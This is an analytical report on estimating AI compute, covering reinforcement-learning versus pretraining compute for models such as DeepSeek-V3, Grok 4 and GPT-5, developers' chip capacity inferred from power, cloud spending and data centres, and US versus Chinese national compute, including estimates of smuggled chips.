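The lowest figure, also one of the oldest, comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which puts post-training at 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train V3, or 0.2%. That includes all post-training, not just RL. However, the total leaves out the compute behind DeepSeek's R1 series of models, even though DeepSeek also trained V3 on reasoning from them.

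Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's RL training of R1-Zero used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model, V3. This looks too high. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the base 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a fifth would be about 6.6 × 10²³. Epoch AI describes 8,000 RL steps, so each step would have had to process about 280 million tokens to use that much compute. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, that is 28,000 rollouts a step, more than twice the cap that Microsoft AI used a year and a half later. Later in 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) credited part of V3.2's performance to a larger post-training budget.

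American companies have mostly disclosed RL compute as a multiple of an earlier model's, without giving the earlier figure. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports xAI's statement that it used ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates Grok 3's training compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4's RL therefore took about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if RL was 1% of Grok 3's training compute, or 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it was 10%. Even the smaller figure exceeds Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4o's training.

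Cursor has come closest to giving a ratio of RL to pretraining compute. Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of the company's announcement, reports that Cursor scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model. Digital Applied, a vendor's blog, adds that post-training compute for Composer 1.5 exceeded the compute used to pretrain its base. If both statements refer to the same quantity, RL compute for the previous Composer was at least 5% of pretraining compute.

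The newest Cursor figure is weaker evidence. Digital Applied (2026) repeats an estimate by the online-course company DataCamp that about 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, released in May, came from Cursor's own post-training, which would be 5.7 times the compute of the base model trained by the Chinese company Moonshot. The estimate is secondhand, and it may include Cursor's continued pretraining as well as RL. It also matters whether "compute" means FLOP or chip time, because a 5.7-fold ratio in chip-hours would be only about 2.5-fold in FLOP under Denain and Wu's main utilisation range, and 0.8-fold under the one in their appendix. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2 and rollouts that can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. Both would increase RL compute, but neither gives a total.

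Two small projects published proper accounts of their training compute in the autumn of 2026, and the ratio of RL to other training differed between them by a factor of about 350. For the Cantonese models, the main RL stage took 1,697 chip-hours and all the developers' other training took 327, a ratio of 5.2. Including failed attempts, which took another 775 chip-hours, raises the ratio to 7.6. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), on a model for Indian languages, lists 763 chip-hours for RL and about 52,500 for everything else, a ratio of 0.015. That total excludes discarded runs. Both projects continued the training of existing models, so neither ratio includes the original pretraining, and both were far below frontier scale.

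### GPT-5

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 shows how this uncertainty affects the figures for a single model. Epoch assumed that RL used between 10% and 200% as much compute as pretraining, and its median estimate for the whole training run was 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The geometric midpoint of the RL range is about 45%, which would put pretraining at about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table holds pretraining at that level and varies only RL. Its last two columns give chip time as a multiple of what pretraining alone would take.

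| RL as a share of pretraining FLOP | Total FLOP | Chip time, RL utilisation 5–20% | Chip time, RL utilisation 1–10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 45% | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 200% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 | 15.5 |

Uncertainty about RL alone changes the FLOP total by a factor of 2.7. Pretraining is the larger source of error. According to Kourabi and Patel, GPT-5 shares its base model with GPT-4o, and Epoch AI's compute range for GPT-4o spans a factor of five. If the two errors are independent, RL accounts for a little under 30% of the variance on a logarithmic scale. RL may be the larger source of error for chip time, because uncertainty about RL alone changes that total by a factor of 4.5 or 9, depending on the utilisation range.

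According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, but it used less than its predecessor, which seemed to confirm headlines about the end of scaling. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) instead attributes the drop to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model, because it was under pressure from competitors and had too little time to do the same on a larger one.

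Whether GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 could depend on its RL. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a low-precision figure inferred from test scores. On that figure, GPT-5 used more if its RL compute exceeded about 86% of its pretraining compute, which is well inside the assumed range. But Epoch AI also puts the cost of GPT-4.5's pretraining at roughly $200 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation, that buys about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than GPT-5's total even if its RL compute was 200% of pretraining. Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more, and that seems right, but the conclusion is less secure than a comparison of the two medians suggests.

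### Is RL too small to matter?

Until about September 2024, analysts could leave out RL compute with little effect on their estimates. Epoch AI estimates that most language models before then used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. It thought that even the RL compute for o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, was probably less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. An error of that size is well within the threefold margin of error for even the best-documented models in Epoch AI's database.

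Developers have rapidly increased the compute they use for reasoning training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that it was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Early reasoning training improved models a lot for little compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of post-training with the new methods let a developer cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million and get the same performance. This efficiency can be used to argue that developers did not need much compute for reasoning training, but the high returns also gave them a reason to use more.

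If RL compute started at the level Epoch AI suggests for o1, it can't have kept growing at that rate for long. About eleven months separate the first reasoning models from GPT-5, and even tenfold growth every five months would have multiplied RL compute by about 160 over that period. That would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 160%, near the top of the range for GPT-5, or from 10% to 1,600%, far above the range. So either RL compute started very small or its growth slowed early. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that the pace could not continue for much more than a year, because RL would by then make up most of the training budget.

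The eventual balance between RL and pretraining compute depends on how their returns compare at large budgets, and small-scale research gives mixed answers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds, in experiments on small models, that the best split heavily favours pretraining at first, then shifts towards RL as the total budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds, in a simplified theoretical model, that RL's best share rises at first and then falls, with pretraining always getting the largest share. An outsider can't infer from either paper how a frontier lab used hundreds of thousands of chips.

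Pretraining has grown too. DeepSeek-V4's larger model used about three times as much pretraining compute as V3, and Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI has fixed the pretraining problems that kept it on one base model for 18 months. RL compute could therefore keep rising while its share of training compute falls.

It is no longer reasonable to count RL compute as zero for a leading reasoning or coding model. Cursor's disclosures suggest that RL can use more compute than the base model's pretraining, and Microsoft AI's largest RL job used more than half as many chips as its pretraining run. But no leading lab has published a total for RL compute that outsiders could compare with its pretraining compute. For a closed frontier model in late 2026, a fair estimate of RL compute is still 10–200% of pretraining FLOP, and a specialised coding model could well exceed that range.

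## Estimating a company's total computing capacity from power, spending and data centres

A developer's total computing capacity limits how much unreported compute it could be using for reinforcement learning. Developers rarely say exactly which chips they have, so Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates for five American developers start from indirect evidence, such as the electricity available to a developer's computers, its cloud bills, its parent company's chip purchases and satellite images of its data centres.

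Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes how its researchers estimate a developer's capacity. They choose a range of plausible values for each uncertain input. A computer draws one value from each range, calculates the capacity, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results is the interval. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ranges involve some guesswork, so the reliability of the intervals depends on the researchers' judgement.

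### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its electrical capacity over time. Converting gigawatts into chips requires knowing how much power each chip uses, including its share of the server's power. Epoch AI puts this at 1,275 watts for an H100 and adds about 14% for other computing equipment, for a total of 1,453 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, uses 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt can therefore power about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s, or 1,210 if they are GB200s. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would come to 1.3 million H100e if it used only H100s, and 2.3 million if it used only GB200s.

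OpenAI hasn't published its mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that the mix OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold that year, allowing for a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. This seems reasonable, because OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts and so keeps its old chips as it adds new ones.

| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated capacity | H100e per megawatt |
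|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | 920 |

Power grew 9.5-fold over the two years while computing capacity grew 17-fold, so an estimate based on power alone would have missed almost half of the growth. The 1.3 gigawatts that OpenAI added in 2025 supported about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, which implies roughly two thirds of the new power went to Blackwell chips.

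The 90% interval for the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. Part of the uncertainty is whether OpenAI's power figures include cooling and other overhead. If they do, the computers had less power and the estimate falls to just over a million H100e. Epoch AI gives this a 10% chance, partly because that estimate looks too low. Rounding hardly matters for the 2025 figure of 1.9 gigawatts, but the 2023 figure of 0.2 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25. On rounding alone, power could have grown anywhere from about 7.5-fold to 13-fold over that period.

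### Checking against the cloud bill

OpenAI's spending provides a nearly independent check. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The analyst first has to turn those annual totals into the rate at which OpenAI was spending on 31 December:

> capacity at year-end = annual spending rate at year-end ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

If OpenAI's spending grew at a constant percentage rate, it was about $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $24.4 billion a year at the end of 2025. Based on spending, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. That is 6% below the estimate from power. At a spending rate of $24.4 billion a year, this capacity implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour.

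The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024. The spending method gives 506,000 H100e (297,000 to 773,000) and the power method gives 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000). (The table's 386,000 comes from a slightly different version of the power calculation.) The intervals overlap, so the estimates are compatible, but they imply quite different growth. OpenAI's capacity grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power estimates and 3.2-fold by the spending estimates. If it grew at those rates for another year from 1.7 million, it would reach 7.7 million or 5.5 million respectively.

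If OpenAI was spending $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024 and had only 384,000 H100e, it was paying about $3 per H100e-hour, more than the $1.50–2.50 that Epoch AI thinks Anthropic paid at the time. OpenAI's spending may still have been well below $10.2 billion a year in December 2024 and then risen steeply, or its bill may have covered more than chip time. Epoch AI relies on the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly for the relevant dates. I think this is the right choice for estimating the level of capacity, though the growth rate is less certain than it looks in the table.

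Spending will probably be a worse guide to computing capacity in 2026 because prices now vary so much. In 2025, long contracts cost about $1.30–1.60 per H100e-hour. SpaceX has since agreed to rent 110,000 chips, about 280,000 H100e, to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's third-quarter bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would spend about $40 billion a year, which would pay for 3.0 million H100e at $1.50 an hour but only 1.0 million at $4.50. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase in spending went on more chips and how much on higher prices.

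### Five developers compared

The table shows Epoch AI's launch estimates for the end of 2025. The fourth column divides the top of each interval by the bottom.

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval, H100e | Top ÷ bottom | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 | Its own power disclosures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
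| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 | Two large sites and company filings |

If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is only about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more compute than DeepMind, but about a 92% chance that it had more than Anthropic. Epoch AI is even more confident of OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025.

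SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because nearly all of its chips were at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and SpaceX has described both in some detail. Still, Epoch AI's documentation gives a different median, 635,000, and a range that extends to 787,000. Epoch AI assigns a one-in-three chance that some of a second batch of 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 was already running at the end of December. That batch amounts to 278,000 H100e, or 45% of the launch estimate, so a few weeks' uncertainty about an installation date can change the estimate considerably.

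### Anthropic's power and its bills

The main evidence for Anthropic is a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 75% of OpenAI's. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips as well as Nvidia's and Google's. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 took about half of the power and supplied 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for the other chips. The average is 865 per megawatt, which gives 1.19 million H100e. The chip mix has only a moderate effect on this estimate. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers it by 15%, from 1.3 to 1.11 million.

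The power figure is the weakest part of the estimate. taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes how OpenAI used its larger capacity as a selling point, so OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small. But Anthropic's spending suggests an even smaller capacity. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's total. If that spending grew at a constant rate, Anthropic would have ended the year spending at a rate of about $10.8 billion a year. At OpenAI's implied price of $1.70 per H100e-hour, that pays for 720,000 H100e, which is below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. To reach 1.19 million, Anthropic would have had to pay about $1.03 per H100e-hour.

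Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips, growth concentrated late in the year, and accounting differences. Cheaper chips are a plausible explanation because Anthropic relies heavily on chips designed by Amazon and Google. The spending data is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's costs draws on projections that The Information reported in December 2025, before the year had ended.

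Amazon's data centres suggest that Anthropic's total capacity is closer to the estimate based on power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, held about 200,000 H100e, probably also for Anthropic. If Anthropic had only 42% of OpenAI's capacity, its total would be 730,000 H100e, and these two sites would account for nearly all of it. That would leave very little for the Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic also rents in significant numbers. However, this evidence doesn't rule out a total of, say, 900,000 H100e.

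### Dividing Google's and Meta's chips

For DeepMind, outsiders know the size of Google's total fleet fairly well but mostly guess at how it is divided. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, then subtracts almost a third for chips that Google had bought but not yet put to work. In a fleet that grows 3.7-fold a year, so many chips are new at any date that a one-quarter delay in putting them to work leaves 28% of the fleet idle.

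That leaves 3.42 million H100e in operation. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, whose customers include companies that use DeepMind's Gemini models and outside customers that rent chips. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work uses 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total, with a range of 32–67%. If everything else stayed at its median, that range would give DeepMind between 1.1 million H100e, which is below Anthropic's median, and 2.3 million, which is above the top of OpenAI's interval.

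Other evidence narrows this only a little. SemiAnalysis has estimated that about 40% of Google's compute goes to DeepMind training. If half the fleet serves the cloud business, which doesn't include DeepMind's training, only a tenth would remain for all other internal uses, including consumer Gemini, search and advertising. That seems too little, so the 40% figure is hard to reconcile with Google's own statement. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion of spending in 2025 under a heading that mostly covers shared AI research. If half of that went on compute, at the low prices that Google's own chips may allow, DeepMind would have had over a million H100e for research alone. Epoch AI thinks this may be too high and leaves it out of the calculation.

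Meta's recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, make it hard to tell how much of its computing capacity goes to language models. They run on the same kind of chip, and some are large models of the same basic design. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had 1.72 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 and attributes 52% to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range of 33–81%. It calls this split rough and "vibe-sy", and its evidence includes offhand podcast remarks that recommenders used 50–60% of Meta's chips.

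Meta said early in 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. This doesn't mean that recommenders get most of the AI chips, because the core business also needs buildings and ordinary servers. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of capital spending goes to AI and 51% to the core business. If all the non-AI spending belongs to the core business, recommenders take 21% of the total, which is only 30% of the AI spending.

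### Models on other companies' clouds

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft do the same with Anthropic's. Epoch AI follows each developer's accounts in deciding whether to count the chips that do this work. In 2025, Anthropic paid for the chips and counted all the revenue, so Epoch AI doesn't try to remove them from Anthropic's total. OpenAI didn't pay for Microsoft's chips and received only 20% of the revenue, so OpenAI's total probably excludes them.

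The published ratio, which gives OpenAI about 1.5 times Anthropic's capacity, includes third-party services in Anthropic's compute but excludes Microsoft's use of OpenAI models from OpenAI's. Treating the two developers consistently makes OpenAI's lead larger. Third-party services made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute, and removing them raises the ratio to 1.6. Epoch AI estimated in May that Microsoft's use of OpenAI models might add about 25% to OpenAI's total, with 50% as an upper bound. Adding that 25% and keeping Anthropic's third-party compute raises the ratio to 1.8.

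For 2026, there is less reason to count the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models, because OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's revenue from serving them since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April.

### Watching data centres

Epoch AI also tracks individual data centres through satellite images and permits. The images can show whether the buildings and cooling equipment are in place, but not the chips inside. Permits can reveal what the owner plans to install. Analysts also need the chip type, which they usually have to get from the company or press reports.

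Estimating the capacity of Colossus 2 combines these sources. SpaceX reported 1.0 gigawatts across both Colossus sites for the end of March 2026 but gave no figure for the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 chips in January, so it thinks the second batch was probably not running in December.

The method also works where companies disclose little. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

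The main limit is that data-centre records don't cover every site. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI's records in July included more than 60 sites, running or under construction, with about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Those figures would imply a world total of 44 million H100e, more than twice what chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, so the 12 million probably includes chips that weren't yet running. By 18 November the records covered 96 sites, 76 of them operating, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. These are the largest sites, and a developer could have a great deal of compute in smaller ones that aren't recorded.

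Anyone adding up the records should also check for duplicates. The data behind Epoch AI's chart of the largest sites includes an entry labelled as a test of cooling quantities, with the same figures as Google's Omaha data centre.

### What the largest cluster can and can't show

Pretraining needs fast connections between chips, because the chips combine their results after every batch of text. Analysts therefore often use a developer's largest cluster to estimate its largest possible training run. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from the equivalent of about 80,000 H100 chips to 760,000 by the end of May 2026.

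The largest run a site can support equals its number of chips multiplied by peak speed per chip, utilisation and time. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, one H100e performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. The newest site figures come from TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, a Chinese news item from December 2026. The table converts power to computing capacity using Epoch AI's efficiency figures, assuming that New Carlisle uses only Trainium2 chips and the other two sites use only GB200s.

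| Site | Main AI users | IT power | Approximate capacity | Largest 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1.5 million H100e | 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 0.8 million H100e | 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.0 million H100e | 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but probably less computing capacity, because its chips do less arithmetic per watt. The ranking of data centres may also change quickly, since Elon Musk said in December that Colossus 2's power would double within about 30 days.

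These figures are upper limits for one site, and a developer may use far less. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 and said it would train frontier models on it. The largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, for the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 chips. Inferring the size of that run from the cluster would have overstated the chip count about threefold, even with correct figures for utilisation and training time. Sharing creates a similar problem at Colossus 2, where perhaps no single developer has the whole site.

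The limit can also be too low, because a developer isn't restricted to its largest site if it connects several well enough to train one model across them. Epoch AI's records for May 2026 show 13 operating Google sites with about 1.6 million H100e in total. Google's largest site had 310,000 and Meta's had 760,000. Ranking the two companies by their largest site would put Meta well ahead, although Google owns far more chips.

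Cluster size gives no useful limit on how much compute a developer can use for reinforcement learning or serving. A chip that generates a rollout needs a recent copy of the model, but it doesn't need results from the chips working on other rollouts. Customers' requests are also independent of each other. A developer can therefore spread both kinds of work over many sites, bring the finished rollouts together in one place to update the model, and send out new copies. The update needs a tightly connected cluster, but that cluster can be small. In Microsoft AI's largest RL job, 768 of 4,864 chips updated the model.

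At the end of 2025, Anthropic's largest site held 470,000 H100e, about 39% of its estimated total. OpenAI's largest was Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, which held 370,000. OpenAI shared that site with Microsoft, so it accounted for at most 21% of OpenAI's total. Anthropic therefore had at least 1.3 times as much capacity as OpenAI at its largest site, but OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much in total. Capacity at the largest site may be some guide to which company could run the larger pretraining job, but total capacity is the better guide for RL and serving.

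### When memory is the limit

All of these totals use a unit that counts only arithmetic, but the speed of generating text often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. To produce one token, a chip has to read every active parameter and perform about two operations with it. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second. At that rate, the chip could perform about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If each parameter takes up one byte, a chip handling a single request would use about 0.3% of its arithmetic speed.

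Providers get around this by handling many requests together, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. In this simple case, an H100 needs about 295 simultaneous requests before arithmetic becomes the limit. Long conversations make that limit harder to reach because the chip must also read each request's stored intermediate results for every new token, and unrelated requests usually can't share them. SemiAnalysis wrote in August 2026 that long agent sessions strain memory capacity and force providers to move this data to slower storage.

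Measuring a fleet in H100e can greatly understate how fast it generates text. Nvidia's H20, designed for China to comply with US export limits, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 15% of the H100's speed, but its memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes per second, about 20% higher than the H100's. A fleet of 100,000 H20s therefore counts as 15,000 H100e, but when bandwidth is the limit, it can generate text as fast as about 119,000 H100s.

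The workload determines which figure is closer. In the simple case above, the H20 is at least as fast as the H100 with up to about 44 simultaneous requests. Beyond that, the H100 is increasingly faster, and with 295 or more requests it is 6.7 times as fast, which matches the H100e figure. RL rollouts are also generated text, so the same problem affects estimates of how much RL a fleet can support.

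The H200 is a milder example. According to IFP, it has the same processor as the H100 but more and better memory, so it performs better at inference. Both chips count as one H100e, although the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth.

For the world's chips as a whole, the distortion from bandwidth looks small. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the total bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 at about 70 million terabytes per second by the end of 2025. That is 3.5 terabytes per second for each of the 20 million H100e, close to the H100's bandwidth. Total bandwidth has been growing 4.1 times a year, somewhat faster than arithmetic capacity, which Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts at about 3.3 times a year.

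H100e leaves out more than bandwidth. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) compares chips using an index that covers memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. Li applies that index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If the older chips' performance stayed the same, the new chips must have provided about 2.25 times as much agent capacity per H100e as the older ones (3.6 units of new agent capacity for 1.6 units of new compute, taking each starting total as 1).

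Faster connections between chips, which let a provider spread one large model over many of them, are a more likely cause of most of that gain than better memory bandwidth or capacity. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and counts as about 2.3 H100e, so it has roughly as much bandwidth per H100e as the H100, and about as much memory capacity.

No single correction would make the unit accurate for every workload. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the balance of arithmetic, memory capacity and bandwidth needed varies widely between kinds of agent. To estimate the world's inference capacity, Epoch AI had to choose a model to serve, Kimi K2.6, and specify the workload. A different choice would have given a different capacity for the same chips.

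This affects comparisons between developers because they buy chips at different times. If one developer had only the older chips in Li's comparison and another had only the new ones, they could have equal totals in H100e even though one could run 2.25 times as many agents as the other. Real fleets are mixed, so the difference will usually be smaller. But OpenAI's lead over Anthropic at the end of 2025 was about 1.5 times in H100e, and a moderate difference in chip mix could halve or double that lead for this kind of work.

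## Estimating national compute: the United States and China

A country's compute can mean the chips located there, the chips its companies own, the chips its companies use, or the chips its leading AI developers use. For China, the largest of the first three counts is nearly three times the smallest, because smugglers bring in chips that no seller records as Chinese sales, and Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries.

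| Meaning | United States | China | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located in the country | 72% of world AI compute | About 10% | Chips since 2022, published October 2026 |
| Owned by its companies | About 15.6 million H100e, or 78% | About 1.1 million H100e (1.0–1.2 million), or just over 5% | End of 2025 |
| Used by its companies | At most about 17 million H100e | 2.8 million H100e (1.8–4.8 million) | Estimated in early 2026 |
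| Used by its leading AI developers | 6.1 million H100e (5.0–7.3 million) | No comparable figure | End of 2025 |

The location figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which summarises an analysis of customs records and domestic chip production. Its headline shares have no uncertainty intervals.

The American ownership figure adds up the compute owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (together 71% of the world's AI compute), the cloud company CoreWeave (about 850,000 H100e) and xAI (about 550,000 H100e). It's a little low because it leaves out smaller American cloud companies. It's still higher than the share located in the United States, since American companies also build data centres abroad.

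The best available figure for compute used by Chinese companies comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The American figure in the same row is the world's 20 million H100e minus the Chinese figure, so it is an upper limit.

The last American figure sums Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading American developers, and its range assumes that the errors in those estimates are independent. The estimates don't cover Chinese developers, for which the evidence is mostly individual claims. For example, the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If the chips were Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, the cluster would amount to about 39,000 H100e.

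### Counting chips from company accounts

The ownership figures start with what chipmakers sell. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing, splits it among chip models using remarks on earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated price per chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China. Epoch AI's method gives reasonably close figures of 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

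The next step is to work out who bought the chips. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending.

China's compute is easier to estimate, because Nvidia designed some models for China, such as the H20, and nearly all of their sales are to Chinese customers. China bought almost $18 billion of H20s. At about $12,000 each, that is about 1.5 million chips, or about 225,000 H100e. Including earlier models, Nvidia's official sales to China since 2022 total about 400,000 H100e.

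Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, doesn't publish its sales, so Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates. Its totals are 180,000 H100e for 2024 (130,000–240,000) and 530,000 for 2025 (450,000–620,000). Outside estimates vary more widely than those ranges. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at only 200,000 chips, a quarter of Epoch AI's chip count. Epoch AI thinks the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. If 200,000 were the true total and the mix of chip models were the same, Chinese companies would own about 0.7 million H100e instead of 1.1 million.

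Adding Nvidia's 400,000 to Huawei's 710,000 gives the 1.1 million in the table. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share of world AI compute at just over 5% and falling. That share excludes smuggled chips, compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips from smaller Chinese designers such as Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon. ChinaTalk estimates that the smaller designers have sold a further 200,000 H100e, which would add one percentage point.

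*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) took an older approach, listing individual computing clusters, but its dataset covered only about 10–20% of the world's cluster performance. National shares from a sample that small depend heavily on how visible each country's clusters are. Suppose China had 10% of the two countries' combined compute, and researchers found 20% of the American clusters but only 10% of the Chinese ones. China's share would appear to be about 5%. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data in a note on AI, called the Chinese figures lower bounds and left China out of its chart of planned clusters. Sales records cover much more of the compute, but they don't show where a chip went after the first buyer.

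### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) combines two methods to estimate that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first counts chips as they leave legal channels. Indictments and news investigations describe about 280,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips, and two cases make up almost 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch AI lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling.

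The estimate of smuggled compute depends far more on the detection rate than on any other assumption. If three quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, along with everything in the smaller cases, and the reports are 80% accurate, the known cases account for about 150,000 H100e. The total would then be about 610,000 if investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling (Epoch AI's median assumption), 190,000 if they detect 80%, and 1.5 million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its assumed detection rate relies on evidence from tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it is close to a guess.

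The second method is based on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers that journalists have found (38–150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might handle in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid the open market. This gives an estimate of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

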